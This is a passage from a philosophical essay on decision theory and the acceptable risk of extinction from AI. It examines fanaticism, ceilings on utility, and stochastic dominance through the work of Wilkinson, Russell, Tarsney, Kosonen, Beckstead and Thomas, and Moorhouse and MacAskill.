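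Another argument for fanaticism relies on Scale Independence, the idea that multiplying all the values in two gambles by the same positive number should not change which gamble is better. Suppose that fanaticism is false because no prize, at a chance of ε, is better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. If we divide every value by a million, it follows that no prize at a chance of ε is better than a certain benefit worth a thousandth of a life. The same goes for any smaller benefit. To avoid this, an opponent of fanaticism has to give up Scale Independence or, Wilkinson argues, accept rankings that are absurdly sensitive to tiny changes in probability. But giving up Scale Independence doesn't seem like a serious problem. Many sensible people would risk €10 on terms they would refuse for their life savings, and it isn't obvious that moral gambles must be different.

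The argument Wilkinson considers strongest involves the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is largely unknown. Suppose that fanaticism is false. Then some long shot is no better than a safe option, even though its expected value is higher. Now add uncertainty about how well or badly life went in the Indus Valley, which neither option can affect. Given enough uncertainty of the right kind, the long shot stochastically dominates the safe option. When the total includes the ancient lives, the long shot is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some, so it is now better. But if archaeologists discovered what happened, the long shot would again be no better than the safe option, whatever they had found. The chooser would prefer the long shot while knowing that any possible discovery would remove the preference. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

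This argument needs three main premises:

- **Stochastic Dominance:** if one option dominates another, it is better. Hardly anyone disputes this.
- **Background Independence:** known facts about distant people whom nobody can affect make no difference to which option is better. Many utility functions with ceilings violate this, because a world with a splendid history is already closer to the ceiling.
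- **Negative Reflection:** if one option would not be better than another under any answer to some question, it is not better before the answer is known. This is the premise that causes the most trouble.

### Russell's contradictions

Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that these premises cannot support fanaticism, because Stochastic Dominance and Negative Reflection together imply that it is false. If fanaticism is true, some gambles, like the St Petersburg game, are better than any of their own possible results. Suppose *X* and *Y* are two such gambles that run independently, and *Y* has slightly better prizes. Then *Y* stochastically dominates *X*, so *Y* is better. But whatever result *Y* gives, it is a finite prize, which is no better than the still unplayed *X*. Negative Reflection then implies that *Y* is not better than *X*, which is a contradiction.

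Russell also challenges an argument by Beckstead and Thomas that what happens in distant galaxies should not affect which local option is better. Russell calls the general principle Separability: *X* is better than *Y* exactly when *X* together with any distant gamble *A* is better than *Y* together with *A*. Given some modest assumptions, Separability implies fanaticism. Separability seems even harder to deny than Negative Reflection, but it too conflicts with Stochastic Dominance.

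The proof uses three gambles whose prizes are happy lives. Gamble *W* is a St Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8 or more lives with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Gambles *X* and *Y* have the same probabilities but create one life fewer each time, so 1, 3, 7 and so on. *W* dominates both, so it is better than either. By Separability, a copy of *W* here and another in a distant galaxy must then be better than *X* here and *Y* there. But suppose that *X* and *Y* depend on *W*'s result, *n*, and on one extra coin toss:

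| Gamble | Lives if the extra coin lands heads | Lives if it lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | *n* | *n* |
| *X* | 1 | 2*n* − 1 |
| *Y* | 2*n* − 1 | 1 |
| *X* and *Y* together | 2*n* | 2*n* |
| Two copies of *W* | 2*n* | 2*n* |

*X* and *Y* still have the right probabilities. For example, *X* has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, when the coin lands heads, and a 1/4 chance of creating three lives, when it lands tails and *n* is 2. But *X* and *Y* together always create as many lives as two copies of *W*, so the two copies of *W* cannot be better than *X* and *Y* together.

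Defenders of fanaticism can fall back on a weaker version of Separability that covers only gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Russell proves that this version is consistent with Stochastic Dominance, and that the two together imply fanaticism as long as improvements in one place can always make up for losses in another. The AI gamble has only three outcomes, so the weaker version would cover it. But Separability was appealing because distant galaxies seem irrelevant, and Russell asks why they should be irrelevant only when the number of possible outcomes is finite.

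Background Independence does not rule out a ceiling on utility. In one of Russell's examples, the utility of *n* happy lives is −2<sup>−*n*</sup>, which has a ceiling of 0. Adding 100 known happy lives elsewhere divides every utility by 2<sup>100</sup>, so the ranking stays the same. But if miserable lives count as negative numbers, this function has no floor. A person with this utility function would never be fanatical about gains but would be fanatical about losses, accepting a certain harm to avoid the slightest chance of a sufficiently terrible one. Russell proves more generally that, given Background Independence and several standard assumptions, at least one of the two forms of fanaticism must be true. Russell concludes that every consistent position is strange and that confidence in any of them is premature.

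### Doubts about the right theory

Someone who thinks utility probably has a ceiling may still end up a fanatic. Beckstead and Thomas consider a person who is unsure which theory of value is correct and uses expected utility to handle that uncertainty, as many philosophers recommend. They assume that the person ranks option *A* at least as high as option *B* if every theory they find at all credible does, and strictly higher if at least one of those theories also ranks it strictly higher. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the person's utility must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities. If even one theory's utility has no ceiling, the sum has no ceiling either.

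Suppose someone gives 99% weight to a theory on which no future can have a utility above 1.05, and 1% weight to a theory on which utility is proportional to value. Both assign a utility of 0 to extinction and 1 to the present. Under the bounded theory alone, the break-even risk is always below 5%. But a future 10,000 times as good as the present has a combined utility of about 0.99 × 1.05 + 0.01 × 10,000, or 101, so the break-even risk is about 99%.

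Beckstead and Thomas regard this as at least as much a problem for the method as an argument for fanaticism. One alternative is to follow the theory that seems most likely to be true and ignore the others. That stops a 1% doubt from determining the decision, but it also lets a person ignore a theory they consider 49% likely, which seems careless when everyone's life is at stake.

### Better than any of its own prizes

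The strongest case against fanaticism comes from the gambles it makes possible. For any prize *x*<sub>0</sub>, a fanatic must accept that there is a prize *x*<sub>1</sub> such that a half chance of *x*<sub>1</sub> is better than *x*<sub>0</sub> for certain, a prize *x*<sub>2</sub> such that a quarter chance of *x*<sub>2</sub> is better than *x*<sub>1</sub> for certain, and so on. Some gamble then gives *x*<sub>1</sub> with probability 1/2, *x*<sub>2</sub> with probability 1/4, *x*<sub>3</sub> with probability 1/8, and so on without end. This gamble is better than *x*<sub>0</sub> and better than every prize it could give. The construction again makes no use of expected utility, so the problem affects every fanatical theory.

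Tarsney describes how such a person's own choices can leave them worse off. They choose between two tickets whose prizes depend on the same coin tosses, and one ticket always gives a better prize than the other. If they take the better ticket, they will see their prize and then be offered the chance to exchange it for a new gamble, based on a different coin, whose prizes are worse overall than those of either ticket. The fanatic knows they would accept, because they prefer the new gamble to any single prize. Taking the better ticket would therefore leave them with the new gamble, so they sensibly take the worse ticket instead. They are then certain to do worse than if they had taken the better ticket and kept its prize.

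A fanatic could avoid this by deciding in advance to keep the prize and sticking to that decision, but Tarsney doubts that a rational person should let a past plan override their present preferences. Tarsney thinks the fanatic's best reply is to accept that rational people sometimes do worse than they need to when the possibilities are infinite. If rational people never knowingly choose a plan that is certain to turn out worse, the problem shows that a fanatical policy can't be right for every conceivable gamble. It doesn't show that any particular bet on AI is irrational, since no real AI gamble has infinitely many possible prizes.

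### The pull of infinite prizes

Fanaticism also makes it hard to care about anything finite. However good a finite outcome *x* is, a fanatic prefers a tiny chance of some finite prize to getting *x* for certain. An infinite prize is better than that finite one, so the fanatic must also prefer the same tiny chance of an infinite prize to *x*. Beckstead and Thomas call this infinity obsession. With one more plausible assumption, it follows that a higher chance of an infinite prize is always better, whatever happens to finite goods.

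An obsession with infinite goods might change fewer decisions than one would expect, since a long-lived, flourishing civilization is probably in the best position to find an infinite good if one exists. But it would change the reasons for those decisions. The main reason not to smoke would be to live long enough for someone to discover how to make life infinitely good, and the awfulness of lung cancer would be a minor consideration. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are nearly sure that no infinite prize is possible. These descendants could build a utopia, but if they were obsessed with infinity, they would probably spend nearly everything on a search that never succeeds.

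Oddly, a fanatic who takes infinite prizes seriously may refuse an AI gamble that the finite benefits alone would have justified, because extinction also destroys the chance of an infinite prize. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, has a 10% chance of reaching an infinite good without AI and a 20% chance with it. For someone who cares only about that chance, success with AI is worth twice as much as the status quo, so the break-even risk of extinction is 50%. Cures for disease, economic growth and even a trillion years of happiness would not change that figure.

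### Ignoring tiny probabilities

One popular way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting. It works for both the devil's last ticket and Tarsney's one-in-a-googol future.

Discounting very small probabilities does not affect an AI gamble with a 10% risk of doom, since neither that risk nor the 90% chance of success is small enough to ignore. If the threshold is one in 100,000, discounting rules out the gamble only when success is less likely than that, so the highest acceptable risk falls from just under 100% to about 99.999%.

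The crude version of the idea can make matters worse. Every outcome can happen in many slightly different ways, and if these are described in enough detail, each has a probability below the threshold. For example, a 10% risk of extinction could be divided into more than 10,000 separate scenarios, each with a chance of less than one in 100,000. Someone who ignored each scenario would ignore the whole risk.

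Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem with tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. The result doesn't depend on how finely the outcomes are described, as it does when outcomes are ignored individually. But there is still a sharp threshold. If the threshold is 10 in a million, an 11 in a million chance of a large enough prize is still better than any certain good, while a 9 in a million chance is worth almost nothing.

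The philosopher Nicholas Smith defends a threshold by arguing that nobody can calculate probabilities with perfect precision, so any rule must tolerate small errors. If people may ignore outcomes with zero probability, then they may also ignore those with a probability below some small ε. Wilkinson replies that this rule would need some tolerance too, which would allow people to ignore outcomes with probabilities below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually outcomes of any probability.

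Discounting also does not cover small changes to large risks. If the risk of extinction is 10% and a precaution would cut it to 9.9999%, the change is one in a million, but neither probability is small. Tarsney notes that such cases are much more common in real life than choices between a certainty and a minute chance. In these cases, someone who discounts the tails may give the change as much weight as an ordinary maximizer of expected value would.

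### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Another possibility is Lara Buchak's theory of risk. In the AI gamble, success has probability 1 − *p*, which the theory shrinks to *r*(1 − *p*), where *r* is a function that expresses the person's attitude to risk. The gamble is then worth *r*(1 − *p*) × *B*. Someone who squares probabilities, like the cautious player of Cowen's bet, should accept it when (1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>*B* > 1, or

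*p* < 1 − 1/√*B*.

| Utility of success (*B*) | Break-even risk, expected utility | Break-even risk, squared probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 50% | 29% |
| 10 | 90% | 68% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 99.9% |

When the benefits are modest, at the top of the table, the caution roughly halves the acceptable risk. Further down, it only raises the prize needed to justify a given risk. To justify a 99% risk, success must be worth 10,000 times the status quo instead of 100 times. Cubing the probabilities would raise the required multiple to a million. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, *r*(1 − *p*) is positive whenever success is possible, so multiplying it by a large enough utility always gives a large result. Only a ceiling on utility can stop a large enough prize from outweighing the odds, however small the chance of success.

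### A range of rational attitudes

Tarsney defends a position between fanaticism and its opposite. The book is about "extreme tradeoffs", which are choices between a sure gain and a slightly better chance of getting a wonderful result instead of a terrible one. Tarsney argues that rational people can have a range of attitudes to these choices, and calls this view permissivism. It allows any utility function with a ceiling, provided that better outcomes always have higher utility. It also allows people to have no settled preference between some safe options and some long shots. It rules out unlimited fanaticism because of the problems raised by gambles that are better than all their prizes.

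It also rules out a sweeping form of anti-fanaticism, on which a large enough sure benefit always outweighs a small enough change in probability, whatever is at stake. This rule leads in a circle. Suppose the benefit is twenty extra years of happy life for someone, and one in a thousand counts as a small enough change. There are 1,000 equally likely states of the world, containing 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000 of these benefits. A decision-maker is offered a trade that adds one benefit in every state but takes 1,000 away from the best state. The rule says to accept, since the trade brings a sure benefit and only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a large loss. If the offer is repeated 1,000 times, each time taking from whichever state is then the best, every state gains 1,000 benefits and loses 1,000. The decision-maker ends up back where they started, even though the rule counted every trade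 as an improvement.

Suppose a company would release any sufficiently useful model that raised the risk of extinction by less than one in a million, whatever the risk already was. It would be following a rule of this kind. Ordinary bounded utility has no such rule, so it avoids the circle. When a world is already near the upper bound on utility, a further benefit adds very little, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of losing that world can be worth more.

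Under permissivism, a rational person in Tarsney's example can keep the certain utopia and refuse the one-in-a-googol chance of a better future. Someone else's utility might have a ceiling so high that utility rises in proportion to value up to numbers far beyond a googol. That person could rationally take the gamble if the better future were good enough.

This freedom makes it hard to settle on a single acceptable level of AI risk. One person's ceiling on utility might limit the acceptable risk to 5% and another's to 99.9999%, and on Tarsney's view neither person is irrational merely for having that ceiling. Tarsney acknowledges the worry that permissivism gives too little guidance, but argues that uncertainty about the rest of the universe narrows the range of reasonable choices in practice.

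## The costs of putting a ceiling on utility

A ceiling on utility lets a person choose a guaranteed utopia over a one-in-a-googol chance of something better. It also commits them to some strange choices. Most of these are easier to accept if the ceiling is very high, but a ceiling that high permits almost any risk of extinction. So people who want a ceiling in order to keep the acceptable risk from AI low can't raise it to avoid these strange choices.

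### Caution near the top

Suppose someone assigns a utility of 0 to extinction and 1 to the present world, and their ceiling is 2. Today they would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for a good enough future. Once the world has improved to a utility of 1.9, they would accept at most a 5% risk for any further improvement, and at 1.99, at most 0.5%. They would then refuse a 1% risk even for an invention that multiplied the number of flourishing people by a trillion.

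Beckstead and Thomas make a similar point with a fair coin, so that no tiny probabilities are involved:

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 10<sup>10</sup> years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| *B* | 10<sup>80</sup> years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

If ten billion years is close enough to the ceiling, *A* is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs lengthening the happy life from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>80</sup> years. With a higher ceiling, the harm on tails has to be larger for *A* to be better. Under the formula from the double-or-nothing game, with a ceiling of 1,000 times the utility of one happy year, the added years provide only as much utility as the first 52 minutes of a happy life. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, gives a moral version in which one extra headache on tails outweighs a vast number of extra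 happy lives on heads. Conversely, with a floor on utility, a single lollipop can make up for an equal chance of a great many additional miserable lives.

Someone who thinks goodness itself is bounded can accept all this, because on their view the extra years are hardly worth having, while the second of misery is a real loss. Someone whose utility levels off because of risk aversion has to admit that *B* offers immensely more good, yet refuse it at even odds. They can reply that anyone who never refuses such trades ends up a fanatic. But avoiding fanaticism doesn't require refusing at even odds. Tail discounting, for example, gives sensible answers there and strange ones only near its threshold.

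Another defence is that a person near the ceiling has something enormous to protect and should take great care with it. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle in which nothing is secure to begin with. A ticket has a 10% chance of activating a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to redesign the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves only 999. A second redesign changes the numbers to 100,000 and 998, and so on. After 1,000 redesigns, the ticket has a 9.9% chance of saving 10<sup>1,003</sup> lives and a 0.1% chance of activating a machine that saves nobody.

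If saving 1,000 lives already provides more than 99% of the highest possible utility, the original machine is better than the last one. So at least one redesign must not be an improvement, even though it multiplies the lives saved by ten and costs one life in a case that is 99 times less likely. This counts heavily against such a low ceiling. If the ceiling were around a trillion flourishing worlds, few people would have firm intuitions about such large numbers, but the ceiling would put almost no limit on the AI risk that large benefits could justify.

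### Distant planets and ancient Egypt

If utility has a ceiling, then the more good the universe already contains, the less any further good can add. Beckstead and Thomas object that greatly improving the lives of the hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty could not be trivial just because wonderful things happened in remote galaxies long ago. Philosophers have long made a similar objection to the idea that the best world is the one with the highest average welfare, which implies that whether a couple should have a child depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

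Facts about distant parts of the universe can also change how much AI risk is acceptable. Suppose the formula from the double-or-nothing game applies to the total value of the universe, and the ceiling is 1.05 times the utility of a universe containing only our present world. Success with AI would make our world 100 times as valuable. There may also be other inhabited worlds, each as good as ours is now, which will survive whatever happens here.

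| Other worlds as good as ours | Break-even risk of human extinction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% |

With this ceiling on utility, a person who would refuse a 5% risk today should accept an 89% risk if astronomers discovered ten inhabited planets. Those planets would bring the universe close to the ceiling with or without us, so human extinction and success with AI would each change utility very little. But the break-even risk depends only on the ratio between those two changes, and the utility curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. With no ceiling, and utility proportional to value, the break-even risk would be 99%.

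Some curves avoid this. If *x* is the total value of the universe, the utility function 1.05 × (1 − 21<sup>−*x*</sup>) has the same ceiling, but each additional world shrinks the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the break-even risk stays at about 4.8% however many there are. The drawback is fanaticism about losses, as in Russell's example of −2<sup>−*n*</sup>.

Even this function gives odd results when the distant facts are uncertain. Suppose that *n* happy lives are enough to bring the universe very close to the ceiling, and that there is a 10% chance that a distant galaxy contains *n* of them. One project would create a trillion times *n* lives here, but only if the distant lives exist. A second project has a one in ten trillion chance of creating *n* lives here, and can succeed only if the distant galaxy is empty. The first project has a trillion times the chance of creating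 a trillion times as many lives. But if *n* is large enough, the function does not rank the first project higher, because that project succeeds only when the universe is already nearly as good as it can be. Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has this implication in some such case.

Another solution is to put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes and ignore the rest of the universe. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosophers Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out that this can favour an option even when another stochastically dominates it in the total value of the universe.

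Wilkinson counted dependence on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt, among the severe costs of avoiding fanaticism. Fanatics have trouble with remote facts too, since Russell showed that Separability conflicts with stochastic dominance. In *Egyptology and fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2024) calls the argument from remote events perhaps the most compelling one for fanaticism at first sight, and argues that its premises can be defended against objections from Russell and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell.

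So the fact that distant worlds matter doesn't rule out a ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a modest dependence on them might be acceptable, but object to a dramatic one, and a jump from about 5% to 90% is certainly dramatic. Anyone who relies on a low ceiling to justify a low limit on AI risk needs a curve like the exponential one, or a reason to ignore the rest of the universe.

### Long shots in utopia

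A ceiling on utility sometimes favours bets on remote possibilities, though many people adopt one to avoid such bets. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians have good evidence that life was always wonderful, but can't quite rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records to hide a past as grim as our own. The utopians can try to give a modest benefit to everyone alive, which will work only if the records are true, or a similar benefit to a few people, which will work only if the records are false. The second option may have the higher expected utility, because if the records are true, the world is already so close to the ceiling that even a benefit to everyone adds almost nothing.

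Suppose history was worth a million units if the records are true and one unit if they are false, and the ceiling is 1,000 times the utility of the grim history. By the same formula, a small benefit adds about a million times as much utility if the records are false as it does if they are true. If the chance that they are false is one in 10,000, helping one person only if they are false is better than helping 90 people only if they are true.

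This is a problem for people who want a ceiling to rule out long shots, but a limited one, because a ceiling also caps how much a small chance of even the best outcome can count. Kosonen applies this to Pascal's mugger, a stranger who promises to help quadrillions of orphans in another dimension in return for some cash. A person with bounded utility may hand over a little money but not everything they own, at least if the mugger doesn't keep coming back.

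The effect on the AI gamble is similarly small. Suppose someone is 99% sure that the present world has 99% of the highest possible utility, but thinks there is a 1% chance that vast hidden suffering reduces this to 1%. On average the present world has about 98% of the maximum, so they should accept a risk of up to about 2% instead of 1%. But even a slight doubt about whether utility has a ceiling can raise the acceptable risk enormously, as in the earlier example of a person unsure which of two theories is right.

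### A ceiling for each person or for the total

Suppose nobody's utility can be more than twice that of a typical person today. Total utility would still have no ceiling, because there could always be more people. If only the eight billion people now alive counted, the total could at most double, and the acceptable risk would be at most 50%. But a trillion people at the maximum would have 250 times the present total, which raises the highest acceptable risk to 99.6%. Anyone who adds up utilities across people and wants to keep the acceptable risk low therefore needs a separate ceiling on the total.

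Kosonen proves that such a ceiling conflicts with ex ante Pareto, the principle that one option is better overall than another if it gives some people better prospects and everyone else prospects at least as good. ("Ex ante" means before anyone knows how things will turn out.) In an example that leaves future generations aside, success with AI would raise everyone's utility from 1 to 1.5, while failure, with a probability of 20%, would kill everyone. Each person's expected utility rises to 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so the gamble is better for everybody. But if total utility is capped at 1.05 times its present level, the gamble has a social utility of at most 0.8 × 1.05 = 0.84, compared with 1 at present, so society should refuse it.

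Kosonen shows that the conflict remains even if individuals are as cautious as society. The example involves Alice and a large number of other people whom her choice does not affect. Let social utility be 2*W*/(*W* + 1), where *W* is everyone's total welfare, and let Alice's own utility follow the same curve. She can have a welfare of 1 for certain, or toss a coin for 3 or 0.5. The toss gives her an expected utility of about 1.08, compared with 1 for the safe option, so she prefers the toss. Now suppose that the other people have a total welfare of 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, whatever Alice chooses.

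| Alice's choice | Social utility, heads | Social utility, tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (1 or 1) | 1.83 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| Coin toss (3 or 0.5) | 1.86 | 0.67 | 1.26 |

The toss is better for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else, but it has lower social utility. Alice would win only when the total is already high, so her gain would add little to social utility, and she would lose when a loss reduces it much more. The value of the toss therefore depends on how other people fare, just as the earlier case depended on distant planets.

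Kosonen notes that rival theories that ignore tiny probabilities also violate ex ante Pareto. Suppose someone fires a gun into the air at a crowded celebration. Each person enjoys the excitement and, on these theories, can ignore their own negligible chance of being hit. The shot therefore improves everyone's prospects, even though the bullet will very probably hit somebody. Kosonen also cites a result of Goodsell's that many theories conflict with the principle if there is no ceiling on how well an individual's life can go.

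Breaking the principle also has some appeal when everyone's fate is linked. A 20% chance that everyone dies together gives each individual the same prospects as a separate 20% chance of death for each person, which would kill about 1.6 billion people and leave 6.4 billion. The expected sum of utilities is also the same. With a ceiling of 1.05 on the total, the shared risk has a social utility of 0.80 and the separate risks have about 0.99. People who think extinction is much worse than the same expected number of separate deaths may welcome this difference. But refusing a gamble on behalf of eight billion people is still uncomfortable when they all understand that the risk is shared and would all prefer to take it.

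### How near the ceiling is the present world?

Even people who accept all these drawbacks can disagree greatly about how much AI risk is justified, because they place the ceiling at different heights. Suppose success would make the world *x* times as valuable as it is now. If there are no other inhabited worlds, the formula above gives a break-even risk of (1 − 1/*M*) × (1 − 1/*x*). The first factor is the highest risk the ceiling permits, and the second is the break-even risk for someone whose utility is proportional to value.

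| Share of the ceiling already reached (1/*M*) | Success is 2 times as valuable | 10 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| 50% | 25% | 45% | 50% |
| 10% | 45% | 81% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 50% | 90% | 99.9% |

Two people could agree that utility has a ceiling and that success would make the world ten times as valuable, yet differ by 63 percentage points in how much AI risk they would accept, because one thinks we have reached 80% of the ceiling and the other thinks we have reached 10%.

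Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this kind of disagreement on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could realistically achieve is 1. They define value through gambles, so it is a utility in the sense used here. Their example is a "common-sense utopia", a very good future confined to our solar system. For illustration, they value it at 0.8 on views with a fairly low ceiling and 0.0001 on a view with no ceiling. To reach the best future, people in that utopia should accept an extinction risk of up to 20% on the first kind of view and up to 99.99% on the second. The present world is presumably worse than the utopia, so even the view with a low ceiling would permit a risk above 20% today, unless carrying on without AI would probably lead to something as good as the utopia.

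The main argument for a low ceiling is the intuition that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a gamble that gives a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. A very high ceiling does not fit this intuition. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, and if the ceiling is high enough for most of them to matter, filling one galaxy with flourishing people achieves almost nothing by comparison. Such a ceiling therefore loses much of its motivation, as Forethought notes in its essay.

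Moorhouse and MacAskill think that most plausible views make a near-best future hard to reach. One reason is that value may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than their sum. A world that scores at least 0.87 on five factors but 0.03 on a sixth would then have only about 2% of the maximum. Another is that the best experiences may be far better than ordinary ones. They cite Dostoevsky, who wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during his epilepsy were worth ten years of life, and a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next. They suspect Dostoevsky was exaggerating. Even if he wasn't, a few blissful seconds are weak evidence about how good a whole life or civilization could be.

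They also argue that a low ceiling may not make the maximum easy to reach. Suppose that good and bad things have separate limits, and that one star system's worth of either is enough to get at least halfway to its limit. A civilization spread over 10<sup>22</sup> stars that used one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources for bad things would then lose at least half of the achievable value. By that standard, the present world, with all its suffering, is far from the maximum. Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this, but then adding a single happy solar system to a future in which vast amounts of good and bad exactly cancel would take that future from worthless to nearly perfect.

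A person could also divide their confidence between the views. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a third each to a view with no ceiling and two views with a low one. Averaging the three values of common-sense utopia gives about 0.53, which implies a break-even risk of about 47%. But the average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best future matters equally on every view, which they call arbitrary. They compare a cautious plan, with a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance each of the best future and extinction, with an ambitious one that has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious plan comes out much better, slightly better or much worse, depending on how they put the views on a common scale. Economists have looked for firmer evidence in how much income people give up to reduce their own risk of dying, as Charles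 Jones does in a model of AI and economic growth.

Believing that the ceiling is far away doesn't by itself justify a large risk, because AI might not take us close to it. If value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average future reaches only about 3% of the maximum, and three-quarters of futures reach less than 3.4%. Someone who thinks the present world has reached 10% of the ceiling could accept up to a 90% risk if a successful transition to AI would take us all the way to the ceiling. But if they expect success to take us only to 12%, they should accept at most about a 17% risk.

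## Stochastic dominance: what can be said without choosing a utility function

People who disagree about whether utility has a ceiling, or how high it is, can still agree about some gambles. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some levels. The dominant option is then better under every utility function that assigns higher utility to more valuable outcomes.

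Tarsney illustrates stochastic dominance with two tickets for one toss of a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. The Tails ticket dominates because both tickets give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the Tails ticket gives any chance of $2. It dominates even though it pays less than the Heads ticket if the coin lands heads.

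### Why every increasing utility function agrees

Let the possible levels of value, from worst to best, be *v*<sub>0</sub>, *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on. The expected utility of an option *A* is then

EU(*A*) = *U*(*v*<sub>0</sub>) + Σ *P*(*A* reaches *v*<sub>i</sub> or better) × [*U*(*v*<sub>i</sub>) − *U*(*v*<sub>i−1</sub>)],

where the sum runs over all the levels above the worst. The chooser gets the utility of the worst level for certain, and adds the utility of each further step if the outcome reaches it. Every step is positive if utility always increases with value. An option with better chances of reaching the levels therefore has a higher expected utility, whether the steps shrink towards zero near a ceiling or keep growing for ever.

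The converse also holds. If *A* is less likely than its rival to reach some level, a utility function that rises steeply at that level and hardly at all elsewhere ranks *A* lower. So one option dominates another exactly when every increasing utility function that gives both a well-defined expected utility ranks it higher. Buchak's theory respects dominance too, because the way it shrinks the chances of good outcomes never reverses the order of those chances.

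The case for the principle doesn't depend on expected utility. Suppose the Tails ticket paid its $2 on heads instead. Its chances would be the same, and it would be at least as good as the Heads ticket whichever way the coin landed. Someone who still preferred the original Heads ticket would have to care whether they won on heads or tails, in which case the values of the prizes should already have reflected that.

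### The AI gamble by itself

Let 0, 1 and *B* now be the values of catastrophe, the status quo and success, rather than their utilities. As before, *p* is the total chance of catastrophe with AI and *q* is the chance without it.

| Level of value | Chance of reaching it without AI | Chance of reaching it with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or more | 100% | 100% |
| 1 or more | 1 − *q* | 1 − *p* |
| *B* or more | 0% | 1 − *p* |

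If *p* is no higher than *q*, accepting the AI dominates, so nobody who prefers more value to less has a reason to decline. This would happen if AI prevented at least as much risk from wars and pandemics as it created. But if AI adds anything to the total risk, neither option dominates, because declining gives a better chance of getting at least 1 and accepting gives a better chance of getting *B*.

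Stochastic dominance doesn't settle whether to accept an added risk of extinction for a better future, however large or small the risk is. This is true of one extra chance in a billion of extinction for a future a trillion times as good as the present, and of an extra 90% risk for a 1% improvement. In both cases, accepting the risk raises expected utility under some increasing utility functions and lowers it under others.

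### How uncertainty about everything else can settle a choice

Tarsney found that stochastic dominance can rank many more options once the chooser is uncertain about the rest of the world. The total value of an outcome is the payoff of the choice plus a background payoff, the value that would exist anyway. A person saving for retirement, for example, cares about the combined value of their new shares and their other assets, and may be unsure about both.

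Taken alone, a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death neither dominates doing nothing nor is dominated by it. But suppose the chooser cares about the total value in the world, counted in lives, and has little idea what the total would be without the gamble (the background). For any level *x*, winning lifts the total to *x* or above if the background is up to two units below *x*, and losing drops the total below *x* if the background is less than one unit above it. Since winning and losing are equally likely, the gamble improves the chance of reaching *x* whenever the background is more likely to lie in the two units below *x* than in the one unit above it. If the probability density of the background never changes by more than a factor of two over any three units, this is true at every level, and the gamble dominates doing nothing.

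Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem generalizes this. A gamble dominates doing nothing if the ratio of its expected gains to its expected losses is larger than the largest factor by which the background density changes over a distance equal to the gap between the gamble's best and worst payoffs. If the background's tails don't thin out too fast, spreading it more widely brings that factor down towards 1. Any gamble with a higher expected value than doing nothing therefore dominates doing nothing when such a background is spread widely enough.

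The spread can be modest. Suppose someone is 95% sure that the background lies within 500 lives of their best guess, and an option has a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two lives. By expected value, the option is worth taking if the smaller chance is above 25%. With a background of the shape described below, it is dominant if that chance is above about 25.2%. If the option might save 2,000 lives instead of two, the expected-value threshold falls to 0.025%, but the dominance threshold falls only to about 0.3%, which is twelve times as high.

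Tarsney's Necessity Theorem addresses that gap. It implies that when the alternative is a certain benefit, a long shot whose probability is below some threshold can't dominate, however large its prize. The threshold is roughly the certain benefit divided by the width of the range that contains the middle half of the background's probability. If the alternative is saving ten lives for certain and that range is a billion lives wide, a long shot with a probability much below one in 100 million can't dominate, whatever its prize. This resembles the rule that people may ignore tiny probabilities, but nobody has to pick the threshold, because it depends on how much the chooser would give up and how uncertain they are about everything else.

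Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) found the same effect independently. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* proves that whenever one gamble has a higher expected value than another, some independent background risk makes the first dominate the second. No independent background risk can make a gamble dominate one with an equal or higher expected value. Adding further independent noise never undoes dominance, so a single background risk can be enough to rank a whole list of gambles by expected value.

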